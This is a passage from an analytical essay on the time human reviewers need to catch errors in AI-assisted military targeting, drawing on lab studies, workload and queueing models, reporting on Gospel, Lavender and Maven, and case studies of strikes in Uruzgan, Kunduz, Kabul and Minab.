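| Swaroop and colleagues | Prescribe by written rules | Average 76 s or 41 s | Departed from faulty advice 41% of the time, down from 59% |
| Tatasciore and Loft | Assign uninhabited vehicles | 25 s or 12 s | Detected fewer errors |
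| Rieger and Manzey | Screen luggage | 9 s or 4.5 s | Performed worse, with or without the aid |

No single number of seconds separates enough time from too little. Participants in the alien doctor experiment were rushed at 41 seconds, while those in the student experiment had at most 25 seconds per student. Even with the longest times, participants in both experiments accepted at least a third of the faulty advice.

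### Why extra time sometimes stops helping

Anchoring is the simplest reason people would catch more of a machine's mistakes when given more time. People start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it as they think, and they tend to stop as soon as they reach something plausible. Someone in a hurry stops sooner and so stays closer to the machine's answer.

A visual search gives a second reason for the rise, and also shows why the curve flattens. Suppose the officer has a still picture with *n* places where the evidence against the nomination might be. She needs *a* seconds to get her bearings and *T* seconds to inspect each place, and if she looks at the evidence she recognises it with probability *q*. Once she has her bearings, and until she has looked everywhere,

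*catch rate after t seconds = q × (t − a) ÷ (n × T)*

If she has eight places to check, needs five seconds to get her bearings and four seconds for each place, and *q* is 80 per cent, her catch rate is zero for the first five seconds. It reaches 40 per cent after 21 seconds and 80 per cent after 37. Another ten minutes with the same picture would add little, because she has already looked everywhere. If a tarpaulin covers the pipes, *q* is zero and her catch rate stays at zero however long she looks.

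Rastogi's experiment contains a flat curve of this sort, alongside the rising one. The AI was wrong on its own in seven of the 28 cases that the researchers had not altered. Participants disagreed with it in only about 10 per cent of those 28 cases, whether they had ten seconds or 25. Even if every disagreement fell on a real error, they caught at most about 40 per cent of the errors. Rastogi and colleagues think the participants knew no more than the AI did. In the cases where the researchers had reversed the AI's prediction, a trained person could see that the facts on the screen contradicted it.

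A larger experiment in the same paper, with 479 people, shows how much seeing an AI's wrong advice can reduce accuracy. The researchers hid three of the ten facts from the AI so that people had something to add. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds for each case. On cases where the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, this group was right 61.8 per cent of the time. Another group had the same facts and 25 seconds for those cases, but also saw the AI's wrong prediction, and was right only 37.5 per cent of the time. This 24-point difference is larger than the 19 points that people gained from an extra 15 seconds in the smaller experiment.

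Another group got the longer time and also learned that the AI's confidence was low. It did somewhat better, at 43.8 per cent. Extra time may therefore help more when people know why they have it, although Rastogi and colleagues didn't test the confidence label without the extra time. Overall accuracy stayed between 61 and 62 per cent in every group.

People may also spend longer on a decision without making it more accurately. Swaroop and colleagues cite a clinical annotation study by Levy and others in which people spent more time on cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that participants in an uninhabited-vehicle task scrutinised additional information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when it came with one. A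 long pause or even careful reading is therefore weak evidence of an effective check.

Time pressure can also make people rely on an AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and others in which people answered first, saw the AI's advice, and then had a limited time to change their minds. Shortening that time usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because they stuck with their first answer. Pressure seems to favour whichever answer comes first, and the officer usually sees the software's answer first.

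### Habits formed in a hurry

The curve also depends on how people worked before. In another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without the timer. The expected increase in reliance on faulty advice wasn't statistically significant, apparently because people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly without it.

*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) reports the same habit among 72 students who looked for targets with an aid that was 95 per cent reliable. Students who had to hurry in one session kept complying with the aid in the next, even when they had more time to overrule it. Complying helped their scores because the aid was so reliable. But a crew that has spent months approving nominations in 30 seconds may also keep doing so after a new sensor gives it ten minutes. An exercise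 that adds time for a single afternoon could therefore make the extra time look worthless only because the crew has not learned to use it.

People also differ in how much they rely on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would over-rely on it in the second. The half of participants who relied on the AI less did better than either people or the AI alone, while the other half generally did no better than the AI. An average curve might therefore describe neither group, and if a commander gives everyone two more minutes, half of them may not use the extra time.

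### Objects and civilian harm

In most of these tasks, all the evidence is on the screen. Checking the truck can be like that, if the picture is sharp enough and the load is uncovered. But to estimate the harm to the people in the houses, the officer needs to know who is inside, whether they are likely to leave and how well the walls would protect them. She cannot learn this by looking longer at a roof.

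The catch rate for this kind of mistake is more likely to rise in steps. Suppose the software has wrongly marked the houses in a village as empty. After 15 minutes a second drone arrives and shows fresh washing on a line. After 25 minutes someone who knows the village calls back to say that two families returned last week. An officer with 14 minutes is hardly better off than one with three, while an officer with 26 has a good reason to refuse the strike. The length of each wait depends much more on the drone, the telephone and the families than on how fast the officer thinks.

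A catch rate does not apply to the judgement of whether expected deaths are excessive, because two careful officers may agree on how many people an attack would probably kill and still disagree about whether that is too many. In *Robots in the moral loop*, cadets who had worked with an AI teammate for three months chose among five ways of dividing losses between soldiers and civilians. The AI's advice emphasised either the fewest total deaths or the fewest civilian deaths. Researchers can measure how much such advice changes people's choices, but neither recommendation is a mistake that a cadet could catch.

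Salatino and colleagues studied the situation closest to the officer's. They asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some trials an attack was plainly justified, and in others it was plainly wrong. The rest were dilemmas: attacking might harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding back might harm allied troops. Participants had either four or 15 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation.

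Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the justified cases, 2 per cent of the unjustified ones and 60 per cent of the dilemmas. The researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI and decide differently, but the paper reports no effect of either the time limit or the AI on these percentages. It doesn't report how often people followed wrong advice, so it doesn't show how often they caught the AI's mistakes. Both time limits may also have been too short to show a difference, since even 15 seconds is very little time to weigh civilian lives against soldiers' lives.

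Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and 71 with four seconds and 73 with 15. The effect of time was largest in the dilemmas. These differences were statistically significant but small, and people who feel slightly less responsible may still decide just as well.

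### Fear, rank, fatigue and real consequences

No lives depended on these participants' decisions. Swaroop's participants could earn a $3 bonus for the best performance, and Rastogi's about $1. Both groups of researchers acknowledge that their tasks were not critical. Rastogi and colleagues add that their participants were not experts in assessing students, but they expect the results to generalise because experts making critical decisions also use mental shortcuts. Swaroop and colleagues are more cautious, noting that prior knowledge matters in many real settings and that they do not know whether experts behave like online participants when time is short.

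Fear would probably make mistakes harder to catch. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that high stress shifts people from deliberation towards intuition when they decide whether to rely on a machine. A crew under rocket fire may therefore get less from an extra minute than a student does. But an officer who knows that a family may die could check much more carefully than someone predicting school results for money. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

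The sessions also left out rank and fatigue. Participants could reject an AI's prediction without contradicting anyone, but the officer may have to contradict three analysts and a colonel who wants the launcher destroyed. She may notice the pipes within ten seconds and spend the remaining time deciding whether to say so. She may also be in the eleventh hour of a shift, whereas the sessions lasted about 30 to 40 minutes.

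Military experience can change moral choices too. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes an experiment in which people imagined commanding a deployed unit and decided whether their camp should take in civilians who were fleeing shelling. Civilian participants split about evenly, but about 80 per cent of military participants refused. Students and online workers are a poor guide to how officers will make such judgements.

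Errors were also far more common in some of these experiments than they would be in a system that a military would willingly buy. The AI was wrong in 15 of the 36 cases that Rastogi's 47 participants judged. A reviewer who meets one mistake in 200 nominations has much less reason to keep looking, so reviewers in the field may catch a smaller share of mistakes than participants did in the laboratory. Rastogi's AI was also only a basic statistical model, and Swaroop and colleagues set theirs to err at a chosen rate. Neither could write a persuasive defence of a mistake, as a current language model can.

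Applying a figure such as 67 per cent to an operations centre would therefore be unwise. The finding that hurried people catch fewer visible mistakes is better supported, because it holds across several tasks. A military that wants to know how many minutes its crews need has to test them on its own system.

### A five-second minimum

In 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes that Congress make this the default for attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles.

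The proposal excludes systems that shoot down incoming munitions, such as C-RAM and the devices that protect tanks from rockets, because the munitions arrive too quickly to allow a five-second wait. Operational commanders could waive the minimum when they need to, and the armed services could require longer periods where many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

The lower limit comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. According to ARI, drivers need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness. More time improves their understanding, but the gains diminish after about seven seconds, and five seconds is midway between these two points.

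The comparison has some merit, because the driver and the officer both have to make sense of a scene that a machine has been handling. If three seconds is too short to take in a familiar road, it is probably too short to take in an unfamiliar village. But a driver normally has years of practice and sees the road directly through the windscreen. She can also brake a little and correct herself a moment later, which nobody can do after a missile has hit.

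The more serious difference is that a request to take over the wheel warns the driver that the automation needs help, whereas the officer gets a confident recommendation with nothing to suggest that she should doubt it. Her difficulty is anchoring, which driver-handover times don't measure. People with 4.5 seconds in the luggage experiment went along with many of the aid's errors, and people with ten seconds accepted about half of the predictions that Rastogi and colleagues had reversed. The driving studies therefore support the claim that less than three seconds is too little, but they don't show that five is enough.

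In ARI's own example, a naval intelligence officer sees a recommendation to attack a small, fast boat, with a confidence score of 94 per cent. She has time to read the score, but not to check whether the radio emitter the system detected is on that boat, or whether the system's training data included this type of hull at this angle. She could not answer either question in five seconds, because she would need another sensor or someone who knows the training data. Since the boat is closing on an aircraft carrier, her commander might well waive the five seconds.

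ARI also cites research on combat identification, in which delays of roughly ten seconds in position updates made identification significantly less effective. It treats ten seconds as a limit beyond which waiting can do harm, and notes that five seconds is well below it. But those delays affect the age of the data, which is separate from how long an officer deliberates. If the display updates every second, an officer can think for ten minutes and still decide using a position that is no more than one second old.

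The age of position data matters more the faster a target is moving. In ten seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres, and a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 150. The identification research is therefore a good reason to show people how old a position is and to have them check it again just before the attack. It doesn't support a limit on how long they may think, and ARI doesn't propose one.

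The exclusions and waivers leave the rule narrow. It applies most firmly to attacks that aren't urgent, where an officer usually has more than five seconds already, as with the truck. When time is short, the exclusion or a waiver may remove it. The exclusion for incoming munitions also assumes that the system has identified a munition correctly. If the system labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, the crew loses its five seconds when it needs them. ARI mentions the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 with less than ten seconds to act, but concedes that this doesn't prove five seconds would have prevented the accident.

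The rule could still help. In the cases it covers, it would stop a system from immediately turning a recommendation into an attack, and if commanders had to record each waiver, others could see how often they granted one. But the officer may spend the minimum delay on something else. Unless the rule required a separate review of each target, the same five seconds could count for fifty nominations that arrived together, even if she read only one of them.

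## Keeping the extra time from being spent on more targets

Suppose software gives the officer 38 minutes to consider the truck instead of three. If her commander sends her twelve more nominations to clear in the same 38 minutes, she is back to about three minutes for each. The software still saves as much time per target as its supplier promised, but the commander has spent that time on other targets.

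### The workload formula

The time available for each review depends on how many people share the work:

*review time per target = reviewers × working time ÷ (nominations × reviews per target)*

Ten reviewers working ten hours each have 6,000 minutes a day between them. If two people must review every target separately, 100 nominations a day leave 30 minutes for each review. At 1,000 nominations, the same ten people have three minutes for each review. Dropping the second review would give them six minutes, but then only one person would look at each target.

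The harm can grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose 5 per cent of nominations are wrong, and the two reviewers together catch 80 per cent of the mistakes when they have 30 minutes per nomination but only 40 per cent when they have three minutes. Of 100 nominations, five are wrong and the reviewers miss one. Of 1,000 nominations, 50 are wrong and they miss 30, so the force makes thirty times as many wrongful attacks when it considers ten times as many targets.

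### Why queues grow near full capacity

The 30-minute figure is also too generous, because it assumes that a new nomination arrives exactly when a reviewer becomes free. Real nominations come in bursts, and some take much longer to review than others. The table below shows the waits that would develop for the same ten reviewers if the pace continued. It uses a standard queueing model in which nominations arrive at random and reviews last 30 minutes on average.

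| Nominations a day | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 90 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 95 | 95% | 50 minutes |
| 99 | 99% | Nearly 5 hours |

At 100 nominations or more, the queue never stops growing. Reviewers cannot save idle time from a quiet period for a later rush. When they are busy 80 per cent of the time, two of the ten are free on average and can absorb a burst, but at 99 per cent they are still working through one burst when the next arrives.

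Time spent waiting in the queue reduces the time left to decide. At 90 nominations a day, a 20-minute wait leaves the officer 18 of her 38 minutes for the truck, which is too short for a 30-minute review. At 95, the average wait is longer than 38 minutes. A supervisor with a long queue can let nominations lapse or tell people to work faster. Working faster clears the queue by evening, but the mistakes it causes may not be discovered for months.

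### Scarcity from events and scarcity from commanders

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when no order can lengthen the time available, as with the flight time of a nuclear missile or the time the officer has before the truck leaves. It is induced when superiors use quotas, incentives or the pace they set to press people to keep up with the software, for example by ordering the officer to approve fifty targets by evening.

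Time pressure can come from targets that may soon leave and from a commander's demand for more targets. Both can occur together, since an enemy offensive may bring a hundred real launchers into the open in one morning. One can tell them apart by asking whether the deadline would remain if the commander stopped asking for more targets. It would remain for a truck that is about to drive away, but a decision about a house that has stood in the same street for thirty years could wait until tomorrow, unless the person the attacker wants to hit is about to leave it.

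The distinction may matter legally, because the duty to take precautions covers only what is feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker who chooses a method that leaves too little time for verification cannot use the shortage as an excuse. On this view, an officer's superiors could not call a second drone infeasible merely because they had filled her 38 minutes with other nominations. A military lawyer might answer that feasibility takes military considerations into account and that a fast pace has military value of its own. That answer is plausible for the opening hours of an air war but much weaker for a target that will still be there next week.

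### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known allegations of induced scarcity concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends places to attack, including private homes, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Commentators sometimes combine the figures for the two systems, although the figures measure different things.

In 2019 the Israeli army created a targets division of several hundred people to find targets faster with AI. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that in the division's first war, in May 2021, the "machine" produced 100 new targets a day. Before that, he said, the army had at times created 50 a year. Kochavi seems to have meant the whole division, so the figure does not measure what its Gospel software did alone.

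Until then, a shortage of targets had limited the pace of attack. Intelligence sources told the magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets after weeks or even days of hitting 100 to 200 a day. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. A senior official had said earlier that year that AI let the army generate targets faster than it attacked them. Once targets were plentiful, the time people took to review them became a more important limit. A source from the targets division said, "We work quickly and there is no time to delve deep into the target," and added that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated.

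Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote the report, told Democracy Now! (2023) that he had spoken to seven current and former intelligence officers, that his knowledge was partial and that the military had vetted the text. The officers had served in several wars, so their accounts may not all describe the same procedures. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, doubted that Gospel was as sophisticated and autonomous as the reports implied.

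The claims about Lavender come from a later investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the current war. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that in the first weeks the army let staff adopt Lavender's lists without having to check its reasons or the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. The army allegedly knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

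Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people if that rate held for the whole list, though the testimony doesn't establish that it did. Checking a target's sex cannot reveal that the system has marked the wrong man, so extending that check from 20 seconds to 20 minutes would still catch none of these errors.

The number of targets does not by itself explain why each review took only 20 seconds. In a Guardian account reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a Lavender user describes handling "dozens of them every day". If that meant 60 people, reviewing them at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes, while a ten-hour shift would have allowed ten minutes for each. Unless this officer had a lot of other work, the reviews were short because nobody required longer ones.

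Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that staff used to discuss each target with several colleagues and get a legal adviser's approval, but that after 7 October superiors shouted at them to "bring us more targets". Truthout quotes a source who said that on days when nobody's rating was high enough, the army lowered the threshold and attacked anyway. If so, reviewers did not get more time for each case on quiet days, because the army added weaker cases.

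The Israeli military (IDF) rejected much of this in a reply to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and its procedures require them to assess military advantage and civilian harm separately for each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the software's output a very preliminary step. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then review it in a "target room".

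Both accounts could be partly true, because the army describes its rules while the officers describe what they did in particular weeks. The army didn't disclose in its reply how many reviewers it had, how many nominations they received or how long they took, so outsiders cannot complete the workload formula. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully check the reports unless the army opens its systems. Many later works, including those by Human Rights Watch and by Amoroso and colleagues, repeat the 20-second figure from Abraham without independently confirming it.

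### Maven and the war in Iran

The American military has said more about its pace. Its Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies, puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and the system ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, using about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

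Maven's supporters point out that much of the older work was drudgery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are not measurements of the Iraq cell, but even if they are right, 3 per cent of 2,000 people's time equals the full-time work of 60. Twenty people who did nothing but analyse would provide only a third as much analysis. The software may well replace some of that analysis, but a staff can work far more efficiently than before and still give each target less human thought.

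In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

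An article in War on the Rocks divides the first day by its thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That would be the time available only if one person made every decision in turn, starting when the war began. Many people can work at once, and staff may have examined some targets weeks earlier. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Many such sites do not move.

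In the workload formula, the time available per review depends heavily on staffing. If each of the thousand targets needed two reviews on the day, 20 reviewers working ten hours would have had six minutes per review, and 200 would have had an hour. Both figures are slightly too high, because reviewers also spend time on nominations they reject. The public accounts don't give the number of reviewers or how much of the work they finished before the war.

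Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several people familiar with the operations who said that a language model, Anthropic's Claude, also sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. CSIS says such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can find patterns across thousands of detections. It also cites an anonymous official's estimate that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Claude may not have been the only model used, since International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* credits Grok.

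"We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, adding that AI was not making lethal decisions. Stanley said that a human always analyses the situation and applies context and legal intent. Neither statement specifies how long a review takes, and both would be true even if an officer had three minutes for each one. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no figures for the share of errors that reviewers catch. When Lyngaas wrote, the Pentagon was still investigating the strike on a school in Minab, and it was unclear whether AI had contributed.

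The system's builders recognise the staffing problem. Michael "Erik" Kurilla, a retired general who led American forces in the region during the 2025 bombing of Iran, said his command had built a system that could attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours. Lyngaas also reports from the same talk that more data meant more people were needed to review and approve targets.

### The case for speed and the critics' reply

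Commanders have serious reasons to want speed. A mobile launcher may fire and leave within minutes. An air force loses fewer crews on the second night if it destroys most of the enemy's radars on the first, before the enemy can move or repair them.

The broader argument for speed is that a slower army may lose to a faster one. Many officers think in terms of the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American colonel John Boyd described. The side that completes the cycle faster forces the other to respond to a situation that has already changed. If China or Russia uses AI to find and attack targets in minutes, an army that takes hours may lose its guns before it can use them. If preserving review time leads a commander to lose the war, it does not necessarily protect civilians either.

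Amoroso and colleagues reply that fear of a faster opponent drives every side towards decisions at machine speed. If both armies halve their decision time, neither gains an advantage, and both have less time to notice a mistake. But this argument does not help an army that slows down alone, so they want a treaty and treat national rules as second best.

Another objection is that attacking more targets may not win a war. Defense One (2026) describes the use of Maven as putting tactics before strategy, without a "causal mechanism" that links the targets to the war's aims, and notes that efforts to generate targets faster than an enemy can respond go back at least to Vietnam. The War on the Rocks article accepts that militaries must match their adversaries' capabilities, but argues that restraint holds alliances together and sustains public consent. It proposes redesigning human review for the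 faster pace, partly by having AI look for reasons against each target nomination. It also concedes that questioning the machine can use up the time it saves.

The competitive argument is strongest for the time taken over a single urgent target and much weaker for the total number of targets. An army can prepare to hit a launcher within ten minutes of finding it without also nominating a thousand buildings that day. The two aims can conflict, because a reviewer busy with the buildings will reach the launcher late. In the earlier example, with 99 nominations a day, the average case waits nearly five hours. A commander who wants to hit urgent targets quickly therefore has a military reason to keep the queue short.

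### Caps, staffing and minimum times

Human Rights Watch asks states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within the "cognitive capacities of users", but doesn't say how many targets that allows. Turning the workload formula round gives a daily limit:

*most nominations = reviewers × working time × share of time in use ÷ (reviews per target × minimum review time)*

Ten reviewers who work ten-hour days and are busy 80 per cent of the time can handle at most 80 nominations a day if each nomination gets two reviews of at least 30 minutes. Leaving the other 20 per cent of their time free keeps the average wait to about six minutes. To review 1,000 nominations a day on the same terms, the force would need 125 reviewers. A commander who has ten must add staff, send fewer nominations or justify a shorter minimum review time.

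A shorter minimum is sometimes reasonable. Staff who studied a radar station in the desert last month may need five minutes to confirm that nothing has changed, while checking an inhabited house may take an hour and require a second source. The force can set a minimum for each kind of target from tests of how long its own reviewers take to catch mistakes, and calculate the cap from the expected mix of targets. It should set both before operations begin, when nobody is waiting for a decision.

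A staffing ratio protects the extra time only if the added people can do the work. A force that brings in 115 clerks with two days' training will meet the ratio, but its few experienced reviewers may spend much of their day answering the clerks' questions. The ratio should therefore count only qualified reviewers who are on shift, and the cap should fall when some of them are ill or asleep.

As with the five-second minimum that ARI proposed, the same half hour must not count for several nominations at once. Planners could still avoid the cap by submitting a street of twelve houses as one target, so each house should count separately. The system can record when a reviewer opened each file and what they looked at, but this doesn't prove they thought about it.

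Urgent cases need a separate route. The commander could keep two of the ten reviewers free for targets that are about to move or fire, and lower the cap on routine nominations to 64 for the other eight. Units defending themselves against incoming fire cannot wait for a review in an operations centre and need their own rules. For any other exception, the commander should record the reason and how much time the reviewers had, because the minimum review time stops working if exceptions become routine.

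None of this will last if superiors still judge people by how many targets they produce. Reviewers who expect a reprimand for a long queue will find ways to finish early. Rewarding rejections instead would push reviewers to refuse sound nominations. It would be better to judge them by how many mistakes they catch in a sample that others recheck later, and how many sound nominations they refuse.

The force also has to decide in advance what happens when a target's decision window closes before the minimum time is up. If the attack goes ahead anyway, the minimum offers no protection in the cases where time is shortest. The nomination should lapse, and somebody must have the authority to let it. Some real launchers will escape under this rule. The commander can count them and ask for more reviewers if there are too many.

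## Choosing checks that could change the decision

Caps and minimum review times can give the officer half an hour to decide about the truck, but she still has to choose how to use it. A check is worth waiting for only if it could reveal an error, its result comes back before the decision window closes, and the result reaches someone who will act on it. Looking again at the same still picture reveals nothing new, a second drone an hour away arrives too late, and a phone call to the village doesn't help if the colonel has already made up his mind.

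American forces have made several fatal mistakes even though someone on their own side already had evidence of the error. The strikes in Uruzgan, Kunduz, Kabul and Minab show which checks could have uncovered that evidence and why more time did not always help.

### Six checks in order

1. **Identity.** The officer compares the object with the nomination. She looks for launch tubes or pipes on the truck's bed.
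2. **Current use of the site.** She finds out what happens at this place now. A barracks can become a school while its label in a database stays the same.
3. **Civilians present.** She needs to know who is in the houses and the yard, and who may arrive before the missile does.
4. **Independence of sources.** Two analysts who watch one video are a single source. A drone picture and a call from a villager are two, unless the villager is repeating what the drone's operators told him.
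5. **Age of the data.** Each fact needs the date on which somebody last observed it, which may be much older than the date on the file.
6. **Alternatives to attack.** She may be able to wait until the truck leaves the houses, use a smaller weapon, have soldiers stop it at a checkpoint, or leave it alone.

She checks identity first because the answer can end the case. If the truck is carrying pipes, nobody needs to estimate how many people live next door. The checks on independence and age show how far she can trust her first three answers, and the alternatives depend on all of them. Laboratory catch rates mostly concern the first check.

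She should start the slow checks immediately, wherever they are in the list. The second drone takes 15 minutes and the call to the village takes 25, so doing one after the other would take 40 minutes, and she has 38.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

American special forces and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents in Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan, when a drone crew spotted three vehicles about 7 miles away, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The troops had intercepted messages about insurgents massing to attack them, and their commander thought the vehicles were carrying insurgent reinforcements.

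According to the timed reconstruction in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the commander of an AC-130, a large gunship, warned at 5.31 a.m. that he had fuel for at most five more minutes. The ground commander let that deadline pass. It applied only to the gunship, and the drone kept following the convoy until helicopters attacked it hours later.

During the extra hours, somebody spotted two children near the vehicles. Image analysts in Florida, who were watching the same video as the drone crew in Nevada, reported children, but members of the crew disputed it. The commander could not see the video himself, and the crew led him to believe that the convoy held only armed insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes Major General Timothy McHale, the investigating officer, as concluding that "the time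 bought by that patience was wasted." According to Stars and Stripes, McHale found that the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians.

The failures extended beyond the crew. McHale found that poorly functioning command posts failed to give the commander evidence and analysis that the vehicles were no threat, according to DVIDS, the American military's media service. The commander also lacked a clear understanding of the vehicles' location and direction. A US Air Force statement (2010) describes discrepancies in communication, experience and decision-making among air and ground units.

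The military counted 23 dead among more than 30 civilians in the vehicles, according to The Express Tribune's *Investigation into civilian Afghan deaths blames human error* (2010). Other counts range from 27 to 33. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* notes that every occupant was a civilian.

Another hour with the same crew would probably have changed little. The commander needed to hear from the analysts directly, or from a second crew that had not spent the morning expecting an attack.

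### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

An AC-130 supporting Afghan troops in the northern Afghan city of Kunduz attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) instead of the intended target, a building that the Taliban had seized from the Afghan intelligence service. In November 2015, General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, described what had gone wrong. Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American operations in the region, published a redacted investigation the following April.

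| Time | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | MSF | Sent the hospital's coordinates to the American military again |
| Before take-off | Aircrew | Left early, without the usual briefing or the list of places they must not strike |
| In flight | Aircrew | Lost the ability to send video and electronic messages |
| Before the attack | Aircrew | Found that the target coordinates led to an open field, and chose a nearby building that matched the verbal description |
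| About 2.07 a.m. | Headquarters at Bagram | Received the coordinates of the building the crew was about to attack, and had the no-strike list |
| 2.08 a.m. | Aircrew | Opened fire |
| 2.20 a.m. | An officer at Bagram | Took a call from MSF saying that the hospital was under attack |
| 2.37 a.m. | Headquarters and the ground commander | Realised the mistake, after the aircraft had stopped firing |

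The crew, believing that someone had fired a missile at them, had moved about eight miles away. The distance made the targeting system less accurate, so the coordinates led to a field. When the aircraft returned, the system pointed correctly to the intelligence building, but by then the crew had settled on the hospital and relied on its appearance.

MSF counted 42 dead and said that the attack lasted about an hour, roughly twice as long as the military's 29 minutes.

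The minute before the first shot was enough time to check the coordinates against a no-strike list. Staff at Bagram had both, and a program can compare them in less than a second. The staff could also have stopped the attack early if MSF's call had reached the crew at once, but headquarters did not understand the call until seventeen minutes after it was made. The problem was getting the evidence to the people firing. An extra hour of watching the roof at night might have made the crew more confident in their mistaken identification of the building.

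### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence suggested that another attack was coming and that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. American drones followed such a car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid group. Staff looking for a bomber saw him visit what they thought was an Islamic State safe house and load containers they took for explosives.

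At 4.53 p.m. a missile hit the car in a family's courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military said that explosions after the strike proved there had been a bomb in the car, but withdrew this account about three weeks later.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike that November. He found no violation of the law and blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also reported that a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, though he considered the child easy to miss at the time.

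The staff had eight hours, a long time compared with laboratory studies, but used them mostly to follow the car. They needed to know who the driver was and what happened at the buildings he visited. A call to his employer might have answered both questions. But it might also have warned a real bomber, who the staff feared could reach the airport within minutes. Checking the courtyard for children was simpler and carried no such risk. One person with no other task could have watched for them until the launch.

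### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The fullest account of what went wrong comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which cites unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Together with other reports, it gives this sequence:

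- **By 2017,** builders had put up walls and entrances that separated the school from a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch.
- **In 2019,** an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- **In late February 2026,** CENTCOM's staff prepared the first day's targets. The site was still in the database as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
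- **On 28 February, between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m.,** two missiles hit the school. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), from an advocacy outlet, takes the time from a United Nations fact-finding mission. The second missile struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.
- **Within hours,** some Pentagon personnel knew that the United States was responsible, the officials said.
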